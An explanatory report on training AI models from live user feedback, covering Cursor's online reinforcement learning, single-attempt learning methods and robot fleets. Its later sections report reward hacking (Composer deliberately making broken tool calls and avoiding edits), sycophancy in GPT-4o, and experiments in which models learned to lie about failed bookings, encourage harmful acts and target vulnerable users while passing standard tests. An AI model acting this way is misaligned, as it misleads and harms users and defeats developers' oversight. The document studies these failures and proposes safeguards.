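Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5 and 25.3 points higher than the model it started from, and the technical report attributes these gains to pretraining and simulated practice. They aren't directly comparable with the 2.28 per cent rise in persistence, because they are benchmark scores and persistence measures whether users keep the code. Nobody has published one checkpoint's scores before and after a long period of live training alone, which would allow a direct comparison.

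Composer 2 also started from Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 1.5, so it didn't inherit any weights that live users had helped to adjust. Cursor may have carried over some lessons in other ways, such as by designing better rewards. But when a developer switches to a stronger base model, what the old model learned from users is lost unless the developer can teach it to the new one.

Cassano called the live method "pretty inefficient". In simulation, Cursor runs the training and the attempts at the same time, and accepts that some data will come from a slightly older version of the model. The live loop is fully on-policy, meaning it trains only on data from the current version, so the training hardware stands idle for long periods while users work. Each real task also yields only one attempt. A model has to be good before the loop can start, because a bad one would get no users and therefore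 no feedback. Cassano concluded that Cursor can't use live learning to create a model from scratch. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied part of the infrastructure, called live learning "the cherry on top", though Cassano hopes it will play a larger role one day.

In Cursor's published results, live learning made Tab better at choosing when to interrupt users with a suggestion, and made Composer's work slightly more acceptable to users. Both improvements would be hard to teach in a simulation without realistic users. Cursor hasn't shown that live learning taught either model to solve a kind of programming problem it couldn't solve before.

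### Later models from Cursor

Cursor's next releases relied even more on constructed tasks. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model in training had to rebuild the feature and pass the original tests.

Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints about particular mistakes. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools at that point in the record and computed the model's output probabilities with this hint. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. A similar method could use a real user's complaint as the hint, but Cursor describes hints that it constructed itself. In July, Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 per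 cent on a newer version of the benchmark, at an average cost of $0.55 a task. The highest-scoring model in that comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 72.9 per cent at $18.02 a task.

In April, Cursor announced a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to speed up the training of its models (Cursor, 2026). The two companies released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a different use of deployment, in which the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded how developers and agents worked with code and tools. Because these records predate Grok 4.5, they are observational data for it about people and other models, and can have hidden confounders. Grok 4.5 was then trained with reinforcement learning in environments that large groups of agents had built to engineers' specifications.

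Cursor also found that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. This matters for online reinforcement learning too, because Cursor uses the same benchmark to decide whether a new Composer checkpoint is safe to release. If Cursor's code leaks into the training data, a checkpoint could pass the benchmark even if it had become worse at unfamiliar code.

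Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits model-generated text, example sessions from Grok 4.5 and a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits a larger base model and longer training on problems that take many hours. Neither announcement describes a live loop, but this is weak evidence that Cursor stopped using one. The technical report on Composer 2 also describes that model's training without the loop, yet Cassano said soon after the release that it was running.

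SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Cursor's announcement. In July Cursor had promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, but by November the model menu on its home page listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that connects the model to its tools. It is unclear whether users' reactions still update any of these models every few hours.

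### Other companies

Greylock's *RL in Real Life* names Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, alongside Cursor as an early adopter of online reinforcement learning from accepted suggestions. Greylock is an investment firm writing about how products can keep their customers, so its claim is worth following up but doesn't establish that Cognition trains this way. Cognition describes a less direct use of people's behaviour for SWE-check, its bug-finding agent. The company trained the agent on attempts made in a sandbox with copies of Windsurf's tools, and adjusted the reward to match how people behaved when they tried early versions, including how quickly they switched away after starting it.

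RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for building an open-source version of Tab's loop. A user accepts or rejects a completion, the model updates on-policy, and an A/B test determines whether the new version should replace the old one. A small company could copy the software much more easily than it could find enough users to produce a clear signal.

None of the largest laboratories appears to have published a comparable account of updating a general-purpose model every few hours from users' reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic train on some of their users' conversations, but that can mean retraining on logs in occasional batches. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrasted Tab with the usual industry practice of training on fixed datasets or paid annotators' judgements and releasing a new model every few months. Laboratories may do more than they disclose,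 and Cursor keeps its reward secret. A general assistant would also be harder to update this way than Tab, because its users want many different things and rarely give a response as clear as a keypress.

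## Learning from attempts that cannot be repeated

After an agent emails a supplier to dispute a bill, the developer can't return the supplier to its earlier state and have the agent try other emails. Training environments allow repeated attempts from the same state, and popular methods for training agents depend on them.

### What a group of attempts provides

One such method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts a task several times from the same start, and training judges each attempt against a baseline, the group's average reward. This average indicates how hard the task is for the current model. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If seven of the eight succeed, each success counts as only +0.125 and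 the single failure as −0.875.

With one attempt, the group's average is that attempt's own reward, so the difference is always zero and the model learns nothing. The developer could use the agent's average over all its work as the baseline, but that ignores difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50 per cent of its work overall but only 10 per cent of billing disputes. In half of the disputes it asks for the contract first, which works 20 per cent of the time. In the other half it argues at once, which never works. In its next 15 disputes, it happens to ask first 10 times, with two successes, and to argue at once five times. Subtracting the baseline from each reward and adding up the results gives these totals:

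| Baseline | Asking first | Arguing at once | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the average for disputes | +1.0 | −0.5 | Asking first |
| 0.5, the average for all work | −3.0 | −2.5 | Arguing at once |

The second baseline penalises asking first more heavily only because the agent did it more often. This error averages out over many disputes, because the policy gradient is correct on average with any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Cursor's Tab has millions of requests over which to do this, but an agent that handles 15 disputes a month would need a very long time.

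### Which step deserves the credit

An agent may make 40 tool calls and get one final outcome. If training applies that outcome to the whole attempt, it makes all 40 calls more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, even if some calls in the failed attempt were good. Over many attempts at the same task, a harmful call would appear mostly in the failures, but with a single attempt there is nothing to compare. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), an announcement from a Chinese robot maker, gives the example of a tea-brewing robot that fails late in the task because of a poor grasp much earlier.

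One remedy is a value function, a learned prediction of the chance of success from the current situation. If V is that prediction, then

credit for a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step),

with the actual outcome, 1 or 0, replacing V after the last step. Suppose V is 0.7 before the robot picks up the teapot, 0.3 after a poor grasp and 0.35 once the robot has steadied the pot, and the robot then spills the tea. The credits are −0.4, +0.05 and −0.35, so the grasp gets slightly more of the blame than the spill. A value function also supplies the missing baseline, because it learns from other tasks how hard this one is likely to be. Its weakness is that its predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones where deployment has most to teach.

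A developer can also have a judge model score each step by what happened next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, added such scores to the final outcome. If the outcome is o and the judge gives a step m votes, r₁ to r_m, the reward for that step is

o + (r₁ + … + r_m)/m.

A tool-calling agent trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.19 when it was trained only on the outcome. For an agent that operates graphical interfaces, the figures were 0.33 and 0.31. But these agents made eight attempts at every task, so the results show that step scores help assign credit but don't show whether they can replace a group of attempts.

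### The model as its own teacher

Wang and colleagues also tried to learn from single attempts, using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A server hosts the model, and each new request from the user's computer contains the reaction to the agent's previous action, such as a reply or an error message. The judge reads the action and the reaction, scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and keeps the majority score. This method doesn't require a second attempt, but the judge has to account for difficulty itself.

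If the reaction contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint. For example, a user might say that the agent should have checked a file first. The system uses the hint much as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, training the model to give similar probabilities without it. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training minimises this loss for each token of the earlier reply:

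L = w_RL × L_GRPO + w_OPD × L_OPD.

The first term uses the judge's score for the whole action. The second, on-policy distillation, uses the gap between teacher and student. Both terms have a weight of 1 by default. Almost every action gets a score and only some get a hint, but a hint contains much more information about what to change.

A poor hint can make the teacher's predictions differ so much from the student's that training becomes unstable. The system therefore generates several hints and chooses the one that makes the teacher and student agree most about which tokens are likely. It also caps the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities for a token at 1. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the difference is about 1.8, and training treats it as 1.

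Wang and colleagues tested this with three users, all simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent had adapted once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. The table gives the average number of sessions this took:

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
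|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system with no weight changes | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Ten sessions is very few, but the agent only had to learn style, not what a refund or a code change would lead to. A reply counted as machine-written if it had features like bold text or numbered lists, and grading counted as detailed if it ran to at least 100 tokens. When each user had a separate model, the agent also learned no faster by changing its weights than by taking notes. The shared model may have learned faster partly because it saw three users' sessions.

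Online Experiential Learning, the puzzle-game method of Dong and colleagues, uses a similar teacher but needs no scores at all. Its only input is the text of past games, including replies such as a message that the player has hit a wall. To absorb the lessons it has drawn from these records, the model starts from a point partway through a recorded game and writes a new next move, which nobody plays. A frozen copy of the model that can see the lessons acts as the teacher. The loss is

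L = average over tokens of KL(student without lessons ‖ teacher with lessons),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Because nobody plays the new move, the developer doesn't need to restore the game or have any access to the user's computer.

The models were not told the rules of the games and had to infer them. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a model with about 4 billion weights solved 7.5 per cent of puzzles at first, 18.2 per cent with its lessons in the prompt, and 21.4 per cent after training on them. Training on the raw records instead of the lessons gave only 7.8 per cent. In Frozen Lake, where the player must avoid holes in the ice, a smaller model's success rate rose from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own lessons, but only to 22.7 per cent with those of a larger model, whose advice can depend on skills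 that the smaller model lacks.

These are large relative gains, but a model that solves 31 per cent of Frozen Lake puzzles on a nine-square grid still plays poorly. Each round of training also used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games. The rules of a puzzle are the same in every game, so a lesson from one game helps in the next. Billing disputes have fewer fixed rules, and a lesson from one supplier's reply may be wrong for another.

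### Reusing each attempt

An agent can also learn more from each attempt by training on it several times. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a system that stores recent attempts in a replay buffer, from which training repeatedly draws small batches. One processor serves the model while another trains it, and the system loads the new weights without interrupting the service.

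In their test, the agent had to keep to a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. It cut the untrained agent's success rate from 54.3 to 27.2 per cent. The agent then met 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and trained without the repeated attempts that GRPO requires. Fallah and colleagues compared three methods that don't need a group, along with an agent that only kept earlier examples in its context:

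| Method | What it uses instead of a group | Success on later groups (per cent) | Final success on all groups (per cent) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A value function | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | The average reward on other tasks | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| SDPO | The same model, with feedback, as teacher | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |
| Examples in context | No weight changes | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |

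The final column is the average drop from the agent's best success rate on a group to its rate at the end. SDPO's 75.2 per cent includes scenarios the agent had trained on, so the 61.2 per cent on groups it hadn't yet trained on is a better guide to its performance on new scenarios. This lower figure is still more than twice the untrained agent's rate.

Old attempts become less on-policy as the weights change, which limits how long the system can reuse them. The system reweights old attempts by the ratio of their new to old probabilities, as in inverse propensity weighting, and caps the effect of extreme ratios. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept attempts for longer, up to 25 updates. Keeping them for 50 updates made training collapse with REINFORCE++ but not with SDPO.

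Of the studies here, this one gives the most direct evidence that an agent can learn from attempts it cannot repeat. But it relied on a program that checked whether the agent followed the rules, and real tasks rarely have one.

### Memory instead of new weights

An agent can also write down what it learned and look it up later, with no change to its weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using simulated customer service at a bank. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and a task succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations.

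The baseline agent could search the documents but kept no memory. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times:

| Agent based on Mistral Large | Average success rate (per cent) | Tasks solved that the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4 | 0 of 84 |
| Memory, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3 | 5 of 84 |
| Memory, also shown the correct actions after a failure | 17.0 | 22 of 84 |

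Corrections raised the success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, though the agent still failed in 83 per cent of attempts. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. The memories also transferred between models. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent with Sonnet's saved rules, and Sonnet reached 31.4 per cent with Mistral's.

In the experiments by Tablan and colleagues, the agent's stored rules helped when a situation recurred, but the results suggest that they didn't help with new tasks. The agent met the same 97 tasks four times, and it attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later first attempts its memory already held rules from most of the other tasks. But the agents with memory solved five and nine tasks on the first attempt, and the agent without memory solved six. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent didn't simply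 store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and another model could use the rules.

Memory didn't guarantee that the agent would keep an ability either. After solving a task, the Mistral agent that received corrections solved it again on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time. The agent told only whether it had succeeded did so 88 per cent of the time, but on fewer tasks.

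### Context, weights or both

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the options directly. The researchers gave a 9-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. The tasks in each setting had much in common, so earlier ones could help with later ones. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task.

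| How the agent adapted | Average success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8 |
| Weights only, with SDPO | 27.1 |
| Weights only, with GRPO | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context only | 49.4 |
| Past attempts in context, and GRPO | 51.6 |

Past attempts helped mainly by saving the agent from rediscovering how a program or laboratory worked. But they also led it to skip checks. In the database setting, it increasingly submitted a query without running it first. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking, and the agent still did less needless searching. The extra 2.2 points are small relative to the margins of error. The gain was clearer, at 6.3 points, when the agent kept failures as well as successes and stopped adding attempts once its context was full.

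This ranking is nearly the reverse of Fallah and colleagues', where examples in context did worst and SDPO did best. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. An agent can copy a command's name from an old attempt, but old attempts help less against an attacker who keeps changing tactics. Mirtaheri and colleagues also suggest that SDPO may pass on shortcuts its teacher picks up from the context, though they didn't test this.

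The comparison doesn't settle what a deployed agent should do, because the agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment. This gave GRPO the group of attempts it needs, which real use doesn't provide. The context method benefited too, since the developer could keep the best of the 16 attempts. An agent in real use would have to keep the one attempt it made, good or bad.

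### Forgetting and personal lessons

An update that improves one ability can damage another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. A developer can reduce this risk by mixing in older data, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. Fallah and colleagues used an adapter, but their forgetting scores cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind and wouldn't show whether the agent had become worse at programming.

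Dong and colleagues tested an ability unrelated to the game, which was how well the model follows precise instructions. The Frozen Lake model largely kept this ability when it trained on its own replies, but the ability clearly declined when it trained on replies written by the teacher, and the model also learned the game less well. Training on its own replies probably changes the model less, because it only adjusts what the model was already likely to write.

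Lessons from individual users can conflict even when they cause no forgetting. Suppose half of an agent's users want short reports and half want long ones. If the request doesn't show which kind of user is asking, a shared model can satisfy only half of them, however much feedback it receives. This conflict didn't arise among OpenClaw's three simulated users because they had different jobs, so the model could tell from the task whether to be plain, detailed or friendly.

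Facts, like tastes, can be specific to one setting. Training a shared model on one bank's rules could make it worse for another bank's customers. Rules are also easier to correct in a memory, where the bank can delete one when its policy changes, than in a trained model.

### Robots that pool their attempts

Robots face the same problem because they can't undo physical actions such as spilling tea. AGIBOT addresses this by having many robots learn together. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots that all ran the same policy. The robots restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. They sent data from every attempt to a shared replay buffer, including failures and attempts where a person took over. A central computer trained the policy on this and earlier data, and sent the robots an updated version every 50 training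 steps.

The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, even for the longer tasks, which took three to five minutes. A value function spread this reward back over the earlier steps. It predicted a range of results instead of a single average, so that rare successes weren't averaged out with the failures. On the long tasks, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that predicted one number.

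Across all eight tasks, a policy that only imitated people scored 0.76. Reinforcement learning on stored data raised this to 0.88, and four hours of live practice, about 60 robot-hours, raised it to 0.95. Live practice added less than the stored data overall, but its gain was larger on the long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger trial, with up to 96 AGIBOT robots, that used a simpler way to learn from failure. When a robot failed, the system compared camera images and joint positions to search all the robots' successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. Training then gave extra weight to what the successful robots had done, so one robot's success served as an approximate second attempt for another.

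Training with 96 robots raised the success rate at packing a phone and its accessories into a box from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured on two robots that had contributed no training data. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in one working day. With 16 robots, the rate was 86.7 per cent with the search for similar moments and 64.2 per cent without it. Training with eight robots made the policy worse, perhaps because they produced too few successes to match the variety of failures.

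Where contracts and privacy settings allow, developers of office agents could also look for similar moments across their users, but two customers are rarely as alike as two phone boxes. Operators in the 96-robot trial also gave the robots help that a deployed agent lacks. They labelled every attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back afterwards, so the fleet was still learning from a task that people could reset.

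## How live feedback teaches the wrong behaviour

A model trained on users' reactions to its own actions does learn which actions cause good reactions. But training uses only a score that software calculates from each reaction. The model therefore learns what influences the user and the software, and it learns about the task only as far as the task affects the score.

### How a small bias grows

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on human feedback increases it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability p. Light training changes that probability by about

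β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards.

Heavier training can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model initially agrees with 20 per cent of false claims, and agreeing always earns a reward of 0.6 while correcting them earns 0.5. The exact version of the formula gives an agreement rate of 40 per cent at β = 10 and 83 per cent at β = 30. A model that initially agreed with 0.1 per cent would reach only 2 per cent at β = 30, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

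Whether people really reward false agreement depends on who they are and what the claim is about. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between replies. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
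|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with true claims. But Chatbot Arena voters, who most resemble users of a deployed product, strongly preferred replies that endorsed invalid moral claims.

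Sycophancy also has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models that had learned from example replies already scored at least 92 per cent as high for sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned from fixed datasets, so the result doesn't rule out live feedback as a cause, but it suggests that ignoring users' ratings wouldn't be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

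A model can also learn behaviour that coincides with approval but doesn't cause it. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model seems to have scored goodbyes highly wherever they appeared in a conversation.

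Online reinforcement learning should correct that mistake, because real users are unlikely to give a heart reaction to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. But it won't correct flattery if flattery really does cause users to approve.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

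Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the positive test results, despite the testers' impressions.

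OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). In a fuller account, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect across 14 models, with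 inappropriate agreement rising by about 7 percentage points when a user profile came directly before the question.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to get high ratings.

The problem also predates the new reward. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This count doesn't measure the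 effect of the April update.

According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were popular, but they didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the choices in training could make the model unsafe.

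After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026, for example, list a change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But the commercial pressure remained, and Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's chief executive later told staff to make "better use of user signals" to compete with Google.

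### Composer's two loopholes

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to exploit the scoring software instead of helping the user. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from its five-hour training cycle.

Composer sometimes produced an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Cursor originally threw these examples away. Composer then learned to produce invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

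A model can learn to make broken calls even when they are left out of its training. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20 per cent of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt, at −0.6, is the better choice, and training favours it again.

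The other loophole was to ask questions instead of editing. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise excessive questions. Without a correction, Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, but hasn't published the new formula.

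Cursor's Tab model also gets zero reward when it shows no suggestion, which is useful because a programmer loses little without one. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug needs the edit, and the agent's reward didn't account for the harm to the user when the agent avoids making it.

### Experiments on manipulation

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of learning could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave good or bad ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and collected new conversations with the updated version, much as a developer might with a live product. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four settings:

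| Setting | What won good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

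The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. It happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights too.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, whereas a deployed assistant may have a lot of information about its user.

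Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. Suppose one conversation in 50 resembles therapy and the model behaves harmfully in 2 per cent of those, which is one conversation in 2,500 overall. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations would miss the behaviour about two times in three. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the targeting model and the original.

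The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, a behaviour the filter was less likely to catch.

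The users in this study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some were unrealistic. Real users might punish some of this behaviour. Later studies tested parts of the same effect with different methods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The rates were often low, with false product claims by one model rising from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of sales pitches. Both exceptions came from the other model, whose social media posts contained less disinformation after training. Real people chose one trained model's sales pitches over the original's 56.2 per cent of the time, so the persuasion wasn't limited to simulated customers.

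Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these ratings, which the study did not do, would reward sycophancy.

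Making a model friendlier may by itself make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer gave wrong answers more often, by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a mistaken belief. Training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts from users had made it more cheerful, so this risk could arise even if no user deliberately rewards a false answer.

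### Are users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues say that a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, since every step from collecting data to calculating rewards can have a flaw, but that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain when their software doesn't work, so each hack becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the reward.

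Simulations don't prevent reward hacking either. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes unexpected cases in artificial tasks. Users of a coding agent do notice many failures quickly, such as a program that won't start, and Composer usually receives their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

How well this protects the model depends on how often users catch a bad result before Cursor calculates the reward. Suppose approved work earns 1 and rejected work earns −1. An honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a shortcut always looks successful but leaves a hidden fault. Training favours the shortcut unless users catch it more than 40 per cent of the time. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 20 per cent of the time, users have to catch the shortcut more than 80 per cent of the time. Users therefore have to catch a larger share of shortcuts on harder tasks, which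 are often harder for them to check.

Some faults appear only after the model has received its reward. A security flaw, for example, may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user returns, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. That helps more with visible faults than with hidden ones. The user in the booking experiment saw the model's claim but not the failed tool call, and would have discovered the truth only later.

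Other harms produce no complaint because the user enjoys them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Users gave lower ratings for some kinds of harm when there were signs that it had actually happened, but not when they had come to believe something false and, still believing it, had no reason to report a problem.

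Even Composer's own hacks only partly support Cursor's argument. Cursor credits its monitoring with revealing the fall in editing and doesn't mention user complaints. A company that watched only its rewards might have seen an improvement. As Jackson and colleagues themselves state, the argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, and both loopholes existed because it didn't.

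### Safeguards for a model that keeps changing

Developers can limit the influence of users' reactions. The model that gained 28 per cent more hearts in Meta's live test lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score. Cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the gain to 9.7 per cent and the loss to 4 per cent. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is helpful, so that charm can't make up for a poor answer. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. But a developer would have to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with true claims.

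Longer-term measures can reveal harm that an immediate rating misses, and OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Retention, the share of users who come back, would be a risky substitute for satisfaction, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* gives the example of a tutor that teaches less in each session so that students need more sessions. For a coding agent, bugs found months later would be a better measure than whether the programmer is still a customer.

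Regression tests, like those Cursor runs before each Composer release, can miss gradual change if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a test can only detect drops of 1 point or more, and each update makes the model 0.1 points worse. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the model would be 10 points worse without ever failing a test. The developer can catch the decline by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

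A five-hour cycle leaves people little time to judge a new version. OpenAI's expert testers spend significant time with each model, and in April 2025 they sensed a problem that the automated tests had missed. An outside evaluator who spent three weeks on one version would publish results for a model about 100 releases old. Approval before release would then have to cover the training process as well as the model, including which reactions count as rewards, how far the weights may move between full reviews, and what stops the updates automatically. Developers would also have to inspect real conversations, because Williams and colleagues found that general tests can miss behaviour that a model shows only to certain users.

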